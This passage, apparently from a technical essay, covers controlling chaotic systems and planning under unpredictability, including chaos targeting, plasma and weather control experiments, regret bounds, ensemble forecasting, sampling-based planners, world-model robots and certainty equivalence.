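So far, the controller has waited for the system to come near the target state. Troy Shinbrot, working with Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, proposed a way to shorten the wait, which they called *targeting*. Because chaos magnifies small differences, a controller can make a small adjustment that grows into the desired change.

In the earlier example, at r = 4, a population that starts at 0.3000 is close to extinction at step 14, while one that starts at 0.3001 is at its maximum. A manager who wanted a large population at step 14 could get one by adding 0.0001 to the initial 0.3000.

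The manager would need an excellent forecast to know this. Measurement errors grow as fast as deliberate pushes, so if the starting population is uncertain by 0.0001, nobody can tell whether adding 0.0001 will help or do harm. Targeting therefore requires a forecast that covers the time the push takes to grow. If errors double at each step, a push half as large requires forecasting one more step ahead, while a push a hundred times larger requires about seven fewer steps.

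Targeting works well in space because there is very little noise and the forecasts are excellent. In 1982 NASA began to move the satellite ISEE-3, which had been studying the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun, towards a comet. It didn't have enough fuel to go there directly. But the combined pull of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun makes some paths extremely sensitive to small changes, so engineers could use small burns to arrange five passes by the Moon. The last pass, about 120 kilometres above the lunar surface in December 1983, sent the satellite away from the Earth, and it crossed the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner in September 1985. The engineers tracked the satellite throughout and corrected its course between passes, so they didn't depend on one perfect forecast at the start.

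### Circuits and plasmas

The original chaos-control method works only near motions that the system already visits. In *Controlling Chaos Using Edge Computing Hardware*, Kent, Barbosa and Gauthier (2024) wanted to make a chaotic electronic circuit follow any path they chose. The circuit has three changing quantities, two voltages and a current. Their controller measured both voltages and adjusted only one, by injecting a small current.

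They disturbed the circuit at random, recorded its response, and fitted a simple model to 2,000 of the measurements. The model used only the last two readings and the last push to predict the voltage one or two steps ahead. At each step, every 5 microseconds, the controller predicted where the circuit would go by itself and pushed it by the difference between that prediction and the target.

They compared this with an ordinary linear controller, which assumes the voltage will hardly change before the next step. The table gives the average error in millivolts on three tasks.

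| Controller | Hold at zero | Switch rapidly between two states | Follow a random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no learned model | 2.6 | 12.0 | 25.1 |
| Learned model, one step ahead | 1.7 | 10.8 | 14.2 |
| Learned model, two steps ahead | 1.6 | 11.2 | 14.6 |

The two states in the middle task are at about plus and minus 580 millivolts. The uncontrolled circuit never comes near them, so a controller that waits for a close approach before acting would never act.

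A good model clearly helped on the hardest task, where the circuit had to pass through many different conditions. The linear controller held the circuit at one of the two states about as well as the other controllers did. Looking two steps ahead instead of one didn't reduce the error on the harder tasks, but it let the controller work with a wider range of settings. Kent and colleagues kept the circuit under control for about 70 milliseconds at a time, some 3,000 times its natural timescale, using forecasts that reached only a fraction of that timescale ahead. (Gauthier co-founded a company that sells this technology.) The corrections had to be fast, because a delay comparable to the Lyapunov time can make them useless.

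Fusion researchers face a similar problem on a larger scale. They use tokamaks, ring-shaped machines whose magnetic fields hold a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The gas, called a plasma, is turbulent, and in the tall, narrow shapes that work best it would drift into the wall within a small fraction of a second without correction. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network trained in a simulator could control the plasma in a real tokamak by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST kept a plasma going for more than 22 minutes.

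These controllers keep the plasma in place by measuring and correcting a few large quantities, such as its position, shape and total current. They do this without predicting the individual eddies, although the eddies still matter because they carry heat to the wall.

Some plasma instabilities are very hard to stop once they start, so the controller has to act beforehand. In 2024 Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues reported a system for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that estimated the risk of one such instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, then changed the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low. That is a long forecast for a machine that corrects its coils thousands of times a second, so feedback had shortened the forecast the controller needed but had not removed the need for one.

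### Simulated weather

Any practical method of controlling the weather would have to rely on the atmosphere to magnify small pushes, because brute force is out of the question. A mature hurricane releases heat more than a hundred times faster than all the world's power stations generate electricity.

Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested the idea in 2022 on Lorenz's three equations for convection. A plot of the solution looks like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction in which the fluid can turn. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the solution on one wing, which would prevent the fluid's irregular reversals. They treated one simulation as the real world and gave the controller only noisy observations of it. The controller used these to make several forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that stayed and added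 a small push toward the one that stayed.

This kept the fluid on the chosen wing. With longer forecasts, the pushes could be smaller than 3 per cent of the typical observation error. Such small pushes were enough because the controller combined many observations over time, so its estimate of the state was more accurate than any single observation. It could also push again after each new observation, and it only had to avoid one outcome instead of hitting an exact target.

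In 2023 Sun, Miyoshi and Serge Richard then tested a controller on a model with 40 variables arranged around a circle of latitude. When its forecasts contained extreme values, the controller applied pushes meant to prevent them. It reduced the number of extreme events in simulations representing 100 years of weather, though its success depended on how far ahead it forecast, how large its pushes were and how much of the circle it could observe. In 2024 Fumitoshi Kawasaki and Shunji Kotsuki used Lorenz's three equations again, with a controller that chose the best sequence of pushes within a fixed limit and revised it after each observation. This controller needed much shorter forecasts than those in the earlier experiments.

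These experiments show that feedback can make use of chaos, but they are far from real weather control. The simulated controllers could change the model's variables directly, and nobody has a machine that can change the wind or temperature over a large area on demand. The atmosphere also magnifies every other disturbance of the same size, including those the controller hasn't detected. Zhang and colleagues found that forecasts of the smallest weather patterns fail within three days. A controller could confidently predict that disturbing one thundercloud would change the weather a week later, but not whether the change would be an improvement. The Japanese government nevertheless funds research that aims to make extreme wind and rain controllable by 2050.

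### Opponents nobody can forecast

Unlike circuits, people and programs sometimes try to defeat their controller. Hübler and Pines (1993), in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, simulated an agent that could improve its predictions of a noisy logistic map by pushing the map towards behaviour that was easier to predict. When they added a second agent with the same abilities, the two could make each other's surroundings chaotic. In other runs, one agent led and the other followed, and both predicted better, at least for a while.

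Game theorists have a way to act well against an opponent without forecasting it at all. Suppose a player chooses one of N actions in each of T rounds, and each action then turns out to have a loss between 0 and 1. A *multiplicative-weights* algorithm starts by giving all the actions equal weight. In each round it picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then looks at what every action would have lost in that round and reduces the weights accordingly:

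new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The number η sets how quickly the algorithm reacts. In their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi show that with η = √(8 ln N / T), the algorithm's expected loss exceeds that of the best single action by at most

√((T/2) × ln N)

This difference is called *regret*. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, an action's weight falls by about 4 per cent each time it loses a full point in a round, and regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to about 0.001 per round.

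The guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, as long as the opponent can't see the player's random choice in advance. This is possible because the algorithm is compared only with the best fixed action. If one action keeps doing well, its weight grows until the algorithm chooses it nearly every time. If no action does well for long, even the best fixed action sets a low standard.

The guarantee of 107 also requires the player to find out what the other actions would have lost, which is realistic for someone choosing between shares but not for someone choosing between careers. If the player learns only the loss from the action it took, a standard algorithm called Exp3 has a guarantee of about 680 for the same game.

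A more serious problem is that the comparison measures how much better another action would have done against the moves the opponent actually made, even though the opponent might have responded differently to it. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari pointed this out in 2012 and proposed a stricter measure, *policy regret*, which includes the opponent's reactions.

The difference can be very large. Suppose two players choose whether to cooperate in each of 10,000 rounds. In each round, both lose 1 point if they both cooperate and 2 if they both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. One player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous choice. If the other player always cooperates, that player loses 10,000 points in total.

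In any single round, refusing loses the player one point fewer than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. So the multiplicative-weights algorithm shifts its weight towards refusing, and after about a thousand rounds it refuses nearly every time. The opponent starts refusing too, and the algorithm loses about 19,900 points. This is a very good result by the ordinary measure, because cooperating against an opponent who mostly refused would have lost even more, but by the stricter measure the algorithm lost almost 10,000 points more than it needed to.

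Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that the damage can be limited if the opponent remembers only a fixed number of past rounds. The player can repeat each action until the opponent's response settles, and learn from the results. No algorithm can give a similar guarantee against an opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent could punish the player in every later round for its first move, which later feedback could not undo.

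## The view that sampled futures can replace exact prediction

Feedback can't help with a choice that someone has to make once, well in advance. For example, a town that wants a flood wall has to build it without knowing when the next great flood will come. On the sampling view, the planner only has to know how likely each outcome is under each action, and can find this out by simulating many possible futures and counting how often each outcome occurs.

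Xu and colleagues say that the overall statistics of how a complex system responds to a push can be worked out even when nobody can predict its response to one particular push. This gives some reason to hope that sampled futures can replace exact prediction. But they also give a reason for doubt, warning that interventions based on a theory that can't make fairly accurate predictions will probably fail. Both claims can be true if the theory only needs to predict probabilities accurately.

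### A choice that needs only a probability

Suppose a beetle population follows the logistic map at r = 4. In any year when the population exceeds 0.9, the beetles destroy a farmer's crop, and the farmer loses 100. Nets for that year would prevent the whole loss and cost 10, but the farmer has to order them long in advance.

Nobody can tell whether the population will exceed 0.9 in some distant year. But its long-run frequencies are known, and the share of years above 0.9 is

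1 − (2/π) × arcsin(√0.9) ≈ 0.205

Without nets, the farmer's expected loss is 0.205 × 100 = 20.5. The nets cost 10, so the farmer should order them. In general, protection that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth buying when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss rule*. Here C/L is 0.1, well below 0.205, so even a rough estimate of the probability leads to the right choice.

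Rollouts can improve on the long-run frequency for nearer years. Suppose a survey puts this year's population somewhere between 0.3000 and 0.3001, with every value in that range equally likely. Running the map forward from many starting values in the range gives these results:

| Year | 9 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the population exceeds 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
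| Order nets? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For years 9 and 10 all the rollouts agree, so they are as useful as an exact prediction. By year 14 they have spread over the whole range, and by year 30 they give only the long-run frequency. The farmer doesn't have to work out the predictability limit beforehand, because the spread of the rollouts shows when the forecast is no longer informative.

Knowing the probability is still worth less than knowing the outcome. A farmer who knew only the long-run frequency would buy nets every year and spend 10 a year. A farmer with perfect foresight would buy them in about one year out of five and spend an average of 2.05 a year. Never buying nets would cost an average of 20.5 a year, so knowing the probability would save a little over half as much as perfect foresight.

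### How many rollouts are enough

For the logistic map, the long-run frequency comes from a formula. For most systems, a planner has to estimate it by counting. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far such a count can go wrong. If a planner makes n independent rollouts and records the share in which some event happens, then

chance that the share is wrong by ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

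To be 95 per cent sure of an error below 0.05, we set both ε and the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n. This gives n = ln(40)/0.005, or about 738 rollouts.

The formula does not include the number of variables in the system. A rollout of the whole atmosphere takes far more computing than a rollout of one beetle population, but each adds a single yes or no to the count. A planner who instead covered the starting states with a grid, using ten values for each variable, would need a million runs for six variables and 10^100 for a hundred.

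The length of the forecast doesn't appear in the formula either. In a system where errors double at each step, extending an exact forecast by ten steps requires a starting measurement about a thousand times more precise. Estimating a probability ten steps further ahead takes the same 738 rollouts, each ten steps longer. This is the best argument for the sampling view, but it assumes that the model produces outcomes in the right proportions, and no number of rollouts can correct a model that doesn't.

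Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and an error of 0.05 is far too large for estimating the chance of a rare disaster. But many decisions don't need much precision. The beetle farmer's probability is 0.105 above the threshold, so about 170 rollouts are enough to make the right choice with 95 per cent confidence.

Comparing several actions takes somewhat more rollouts per action, because more estimates could be wrong. With ten actions, a planner can allow each estimate a 0.5 per cent chance of being off by more than 0.05, which keeps the total risk within 5 per cent. That takes ln(400)/0.005, or about 1,200 rollouts for each action. If every estimate is within 0.05, the action that looks best has a chance of success at most 0.1 lower than the best action's. With a thousand actions, each would need only about 2,100 rollouts.

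Plans with many steps are harder to compare. If ten actions are available at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible plans. By the same calculation, about 10,000 rollouts of each plan would be enough to compare them, but 10^20 plans are too many to test.

### Ensembles of weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have the longest experience with sampled futures. In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed equations to forecast the average and uncertainty of every weather variable. The equations also had to track how the error in each variable was related to the error in every other, which means about 500 billion pairs for a model with a million variables. In 1974 Cecil Leith instead suggested running an ordinary forecast several times from slightly different starting states.

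Leith found that the average of a fairly small ensemble was a good forecast. Suppose the real weather and each of n forecasts are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². A single forecast then has an expected squared error of 2σ², because the forecast and the weather both vary. The average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/n)σ². With eight forecasts this is 1.125σ², close to the minimum of σ² that an infinite ensemble would reach. Estimating probabilities takes a larger ensemble. With 50 forecasts, the size of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an estimated probability is within about 0.19 of the true one, with 95% confidence.

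ECMWF and the American weather service both began regular ensemble forecasts in December 1992. They had to choose the starting states carefully, because the atmosphere soon damps out most purely random errors and the forecasts then stay too similar. The American service used a method called *breeding*. It ran two forecasts from slightly different states, shrank the difference between them back to its original size, added it to the latest estimate of the weather, and repeated the process. After a few days, the difference consisted mostly of the fastest-growing errors. ECMWF calculated these errors directly from its model's equations.

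ECMWF now also estimates the present weather many times, each time adding random errors of a realistic size to the observations, and uses these estimates to set up its ensemble. It varies the model as well, mainly in how the model treats clouds and other processes too small for it to simulate.

A user can apply the cost-loss rule only if the probabilities are trustworthy. Forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. One check is to compare the actual temperature with the 50 temperatures in an ensemble. These divide the temperature scale into 51 intervals, and if the ensemble is calibrated, the actual temperature is equally likely to fall in any of them. It should therefore fall outside the ensemble's range on about 4 per cent of days. If it does so on 20 per cent of days, the ensemble is overconfident.

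Calibration alone is a low standard. Someone who every year gave the beetles a 20.5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated. Meteorologists therefore use scores that also reward specific forecasts. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average score of 0.21. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1 average 0.25 and 0.30, which is worse, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate.

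For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists often use the *continuous ranked probability score*:

average distance from the forecasts to the actual value − half the average distance between two forecasts drawn at random

If an ensemble forecasts 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the actual temperature is 21, the score is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78. Three identical forecasts of 20 degrees would be closer to the truth on average, but would score 1, which is worse, because they show no uncertainty.

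This score has changed how engineers train learned weather models. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to produce blurred forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a half-strength storm over both. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes an ECMWF network trained on a version of the ranked probability score instead. The network takes in fresh random numbers for each forecast, so it can generate as many different futures as its users' computing power allows.

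The ordinary score is biased when the ensemble is small, and the usual correction can fail to penalize a bad forecast. With two forecasts, the corrected score is half the sum of their distances from the actual value, minus half the distance between them. If one forecast is exactly right, the score is therefore zero however wrong the other is. ECMWF's developers fixed this by applying slightly less than the full correction.

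The network beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in the medium range, roughly the first two weeks. For forecasts several weeks ahead, the two were about equally good after the developers corrected for each model's average biases. ECMWF put a version of the network into regular service in July 2025. In November 2025 Google released WeatherNext 2, which it said could produce hundreds of different forecasts from one starting state, each in less than a minute on a single chip. Learned models this fast make it reasonable to run the 738 rollouts in Hoeffding's calculation.

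One way to make an ensemble with less computation is to add small errors to the starting state of a learned model that gives only one forecast. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study that tried three kinds of starting error with Pangu-Weather, and all three produced too little uncertainty. They also tested networks built to produce ensembles. In GenCast and ECMWF's network, energy gradually built up in the smallest weather patterns instead of passing to larger ones, possibly because the random numbers these models use at neighbouring points are unrelated. An ensemble can therefore score well on temperature and wind even if its individual futures violate the physics of fluids.

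### Searching for a good action

An ensemble estimates the outcome of a proposed action, but a planner also has to find actions worth proposing. The simplest method is *random shooting*, in which the planner draws action sequences at random, simulates each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best predicted outcome. It then measures the state and starts again.

Suppose the doubling system is at x = 1 with no disturbance, so a push of u moves x to 2 + u. The planner looks one step ahead and happens to draw pushes of −1, −1.8 and −3. These would move x to 1, 0.2 and −1, so the planner chooses −1.8.

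*Path-integral control* uses all the rollouts instead of only the best one. It takes a weighted average of the sampled actions, with

weight of a rollout ∝ exp(−cost/λ)

If the cost is the square of the remaining distance and λ is 0.5, the three pushes have weights of about 0.11, 0.77 and 0.11. Their weighted average is −1.85, closer to the ideal push of −2 than any of the samples. A smaller λ would put more weight on the best rollout. In 2005 the physicist Bert Kappen showed that for a certain class of noisy systems, such an average gives exactly the best action if there are enough rollouts. Engineers at Georgia Tech later used the method to drive a one-fifth-scale car at speed around a dirt track, computing thousands of short rollouts at a time on a graphics chip.

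Averaging can also fail badly. If half of the good rollouts steer left around a tree and half steer right, their average steers into the tree.

Random sampling also becomes inefficient as plans get longer. If one push in ten is good enough at each step, only one in 100,000 random five-push sequences is good enough throughout. And a planner that compares fixed sequences ignores what it will learn along the way. Suppose a player wins a prize for correctly naming the side on which a tossed coin landed. Any choice fixed before the toss wins half the time, so this planner would value the game at half the prize, although a player who looks at the coin before answering always wins.

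### Planning for later choices

In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a method called *sparse sampling*, which takes later observations into account. It needs a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action.

1. For each action available now, draw C possible next states from the simulator.
2. Do the same from each of those states, and continue until the tree is H steps deep.
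3. Work backwards from the end. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the C states that follow it, and a state is worth as much as its best action.
4. Take the best action at the top of the tree, observe what happens, and build a new tree.

Because the method picks the best action separately in each sampled state, it gives the coin game its full value. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that the C and H needed for a given accuracy depend on the size of the rewards and on how heavily the planner discounts later ones, but not on how many states the system has.

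Looking further ahead, however, takes far more computation. With two actions and C = 10, each state leads to 20 others, so the bottom layer has 8,000 states after three steps and about 10 trillion after ten. Planning how to respond to whatever happens takes exponentially more rollouts as the horizon grows, whereas estimating how a fixed plan will turn out takes the same number at any horizon.

*Monte Carlo tree search* reduces this computation by exploring the promising parts of the tree more thoroughly. It became popular in 2006 through Go programs. From the current position, the program follows moves it has already tried until it reaches a new position, which it adds to the tree. It then estimates how good that position is. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game. The program then updates the record of every move on the path and repeats the process thousands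 of times.

At each position, the program has to decide whether to look again at a move that has done well or try one it knows little about. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed choosing the move with the highest value of

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times the program has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how much it explores. Here is one such choice with c = 1 and N = 100:

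| Move | Tries | Wins | Average result | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C, which has the worst record but also the least evidence. If C loses three times in a row, its total falls to 0.90 and the program tries B next. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

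With unlimited time, this rule finds the best move. But Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that it can take an extremely long time if the best line of play begins with moves that look bad. Modern programs therefore use a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the leading chess program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

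### Robots that plan with learned models

A program can simulate Go perfectly because the game has exact rules, but a robot in a kitchen has to learn its simulator from data. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a learned simulator from Meta. The developers trained a network on more than a million hours of video to summarise images as lists of numbers. They then used about 62 hours of video of a robot arm to train a second network, which predicts how the summary will change when the arm moves, without generating an image of the future.

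The user gives the robot a photograph of the goal. The robot then chooses each movement by the *cross-entropy method*, a refinement of random shooting:

1. Draw 800 possible movements from a bell curve.
2. Predict the summary that would follow each one, and measure how far it is from the summary of the goal.
3. Fit a new bell curve to the movements that came closest.
4. Repeat this ten times, make the movement at the centre of the final curve, and look again.

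Planning each movement took 16 seconds. The developers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose a movement, even with a tenth as many samples, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, a robot using V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of 20 trials, but grasped a box in only 25 per cent. A rival system trained to imitate human operators moved the cup correctly in 15 per cent of trials and never grasped the box. However, V-JEPA 2 was used to plan only one movement ahead, at most about 13 centimetres. The robot could move the cup only because the experimenters also supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the arm holding the cup and one of the cup near its destination.

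Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photographs and gave the robot only a photograph of the final result. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. For each movement, it takes several seconds to score thousands of rollouts on a cluster of graphics chips. The robot grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted it and held it up in 50 per cent, and moved it to the right place in 27 per cent.

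Larger models generally did better, but not at first on tasks that required looking several steps ahead. In a simulated kitchen where an appliance blocked the direct path, small models often beat large ones. The researchers had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. After they extended this to ten steps in the final stage of training, models trained with more computing power did reliably better, though the smallest still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

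These robots support the sampling view less than they seem to, because their rollouts sample actions rather than chance events. RoboJEPA predicts a single outcome for any sequence of movements, so its thousands of rollouts don't give the probabilities of different outcomes. If a cup might slip, the model doesn't simulate some futures where it slips and others where it doesn't. The robot handles slips through feedback, by observing the scene again after each movement.

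Other recent work has made the search faster. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter model in a few hours on one graphics chip. The model uses a very short summary of each image, which makes planning up to 48 times faster than with models built on large vision networks, and its results on simulated tasks are competitive. The robot carries out only the first few planned actions before planning again, because errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead.

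In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) reduce the waste in random sampling. Their model learns which actions are plausible in a given situation and what they lead to, so the planner has better candidates to test. Compared with earlier models of the same type, success rates rose from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent on long tasks. Planning was also about 32 times faster.

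### Practising inside a simulator

An agent can also use sampled futures before it has to act, by practising in a simulator to learn good habits, as the Dreamer programs do. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. It did so within 100 million steps of play.

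A robot can't safely make millions of mistakes in the real world. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without letting it play the game itself. It first learned to predict the next image from the preceding images and the player's actions, and then to imitate the players and recognise success. Finally, it practised in its own simulator, starting from recorded situations and choosing its own actions. If the result of an action was better than predicted, that action became more likely in future.

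Dreamer 4 draws each new image in its rollouts at random from the possibilities it has learned. It also starts its practice from many different situations, so it learns behaviour that works well on average.

The researchers then tested the program in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of the games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, so even a few successes are impressive for a program that had never played before the test.

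Dreamer 4 did not plan those 24,000 actions all at once. Its simulator keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds. In practice sessions, the agent learned to estimate the rewards that would come after a rollout ended, but it discounted them by 0.3 per cent per step, so a reward one minute away counted for less than 3 per cent of its value. A diamond 20 minutes away would have had almost no influence on the agent's actions. The researchers therefore gave it a fixed sequence of shorter tasks leading up to the diamond.

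## How far ahead a decision has to look

Dreamer 4 gave almost no weight to rewards more than a minute away, because its designers chose to discount them. But even a controller that weights every future step equally can often ignore distant events, since it will have time to deal with them later. Anyone who argues that unpredictability limits every controller, or who relies on feedback instead, therefore has to show whether important decisions can wait for better information.

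### How fast the future loses weight

Suppose the controller of the doubling system, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), pays a cost of x² + u² at every step. It wants to stay near the target without pushing hard. Suppose also that it knows the coming disturbances exactly. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, derive the best action for any linear system with a cost of this kind. For the doubling system it works out as

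u(t) = −1.62 x(t) − 0.81 × [w(t) + 0.382 w(t+1) + 0.382² w(t+2) + ...]

A disturbance k steps ahead therefore counts 0.382^k times as much as the one arriving now. At ten steps ahead, it counts less than 1/10,000 as much.

The weights shrink so fast because the effect of a push doubles at every step, just as an error does. To fully cancel a disturbance ten steps away, the controller would have to push now by only about a thousandth of the disturbance's size. It pushes even less than that, because the push would move the system further from the target at every step until the disturbance arrived. The same growth therefore makes forecasts of the distant future both harder to make and less useful here.

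The table gives the average cost per step when the disturbances are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1.

| Disturbances known when acting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per step | 4.24 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Knowing only the disturbance that is about to arrive saves 85 per cent of what perfect foresight would save.

Yu and colleagues also study receding-horizon control, in which the controller plans as far as its forecasts reach, takes the first step and plans again. They compare its total cost with that of a controller that knew every disturbance from the start. To keep the difference below a fixed amount, the forecast horizon only has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. In the doubling system, knowing the next four disturbances keeps the extra cost to about 2 over 1,000 steps, and knowing the next eight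 keeps it below 1 over a million steps. Logarithmic growth is also enough when an opponent chooses the disturbances to do as much damage as possible.

These results assume linear dynamics and perfectly accurate forecasts. The weights also shrink much more slowly in some systems. Suppose errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the controller minimises the sum of x² + 100u² over time, which penalises large corrections heavily. A disturbance k steps ahead then has a weight of 0.905^k, which is still 0.37 at ten steps and takes about 92 steps to fall below 0.0001. A reservoir is a bit like this, because extra water stays until someone releases it. Its manager could use a long rainfall forecast, but the reservoir's slowness doesn't make rain more predictable.

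Penalizing pushes more heavily makes much less difference when errors grow quickly. In the doubling system, making the penalty 100 times as large raises the factor only from 0.382 to 0.498.

### Acting on a best guess

In some problems, a controller can act as if its best guess were sure to come true. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*. Herbert Simon proved a result of this kind in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, showed that under some conditions the best first action is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were equal to its mean.

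Theil, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, describes a planner who must decide every year without knowing how fast the population will grow. The planner assumes the population will grow at the expected rates, works out the best plan for the whole period, and carries out only its first year. A year later, the planner knows more and repeats the calculation.

A single step of the doubling system shows why this works. Suppose the controller wants to minimise the expected value of (2x + u + w)², where w has mean m and variance s². This equals

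(2x + u + m)² + s²

The action u affects only the first term, so the controller needs m but not s². More noise makes the outcome worse but doesn't change what the controller should do. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* confirms this numerically for a similar system over many steps.

Certainty equivalence holds when the cost is quadratic, the dynamics are linear, and the disturbances are added to the state and unaffected by the controller. Under these conditions, the controller can choose its action using only its best forecast, without an ensemble. Beyond the predictability limit, that forecast is the long-run average. According to Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, a controller that has to allow for errors in its model must change how it forecasts but not how it turns forecasts into actions.

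Replacing uncertain quantities with their means is ambiguous, because the result depends on which quantity is averaged. If the side of a square field is equally likely to be 1 or 3 kilometres, the mean side is 2 kilometres, which suggests an area of 4 square kilometres, but the mean area is 5. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, avoid this ambiguity by averaging actions instead. Their controller finds the best action for each possible course of events, then averages those actions, given what it has observed. They prove that this is the best policy for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise.

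Outside those conditions, acting on the mean can be a bad mistake. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* include a problem in which the only available actions are −1 and +1. Suppose the cost is the distance between the action and the outcome, and the outcome is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Then −1 has an average cost of 1, and +1 has an average cost of 2.96. A controller that used only the mean outcome, which is 0, would rate the two actions as equally good.

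Many real problems fall between these cases. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, showed that the rule still holds approximately if the cost and the dynamics are smooth functions. The approximation is best when uncertainty is small. The result doesn't cover decisions that depend on a sharp threshold, such as whether a flood will come over the top of a wall.

### When the rest of the plan can wait

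In some problems, a planner can prove that nothing after a certain date affects the present decision. Franco Modigliani and Franz Hohn published an early theorem of this kind in 1955, for a factory deciding how much to make and store each month. Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin proved another in 1958, for a factory that pays a fixed cost each time it starts a production run.

Suppose a factory pays 50 to start a production run and 1 to store a unit for a month, and customers will want 40 units this month, 20 next month and 100 in the month after. Making the 100 units even one month early would cost 100 in storage, so it's cheaper to start a new run in the third month, whatever happens later. For the first two months, one run of 60 units costs 50 plus 20 for storage, while two separate runs cost 100. The factory should therefore make 60 units now, and no forecast for the fourth month or beyond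 could change that. The forecast for the third month can be rough, because any figure above 50 leads to the same decision.

A decision requires a longer forecast when changing course is expensive compared with waiting. If the factory sold only one unit a month, it would do best to make about ten months' supply at a time, so it would need to forecast demand about ten months ahead.

Simon returned to the subject in a 1990 essay, *Prediction and Prescription in Systems Modeling*. He argued that people usually build models to decide what to do, and that such a decision often takes much less detail than predicting what will happen. The factory's manager, for example, needs to know whether demand in the third month will be above 50, but doesn't need a daily sales forecast for the year.

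Looking further ahead can make decisions worse if the model is inaccurate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using randomly generated decision problems with known rewards. A program observed each action only 2, 5, 10 or 20 times in each state and had to estimate from those observations how the action would change the state. The problems had an effective horizon of about 100 steps, but the program did better when it planned over a shorter one. The best planning horizon grew as the program got more data.

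Jiang and colleagues explain this as *overfitting*, in which a program treats accidents in its data as real patterns. A program that maximizes only the next reward chooses the same actions regardless of errors in its estimates of what follows. With a long enough horizon, a problem with ten states and two actions has at least 256 policies that could look best, depending on those estimates, so an accident in the data can make a bad policy look good.

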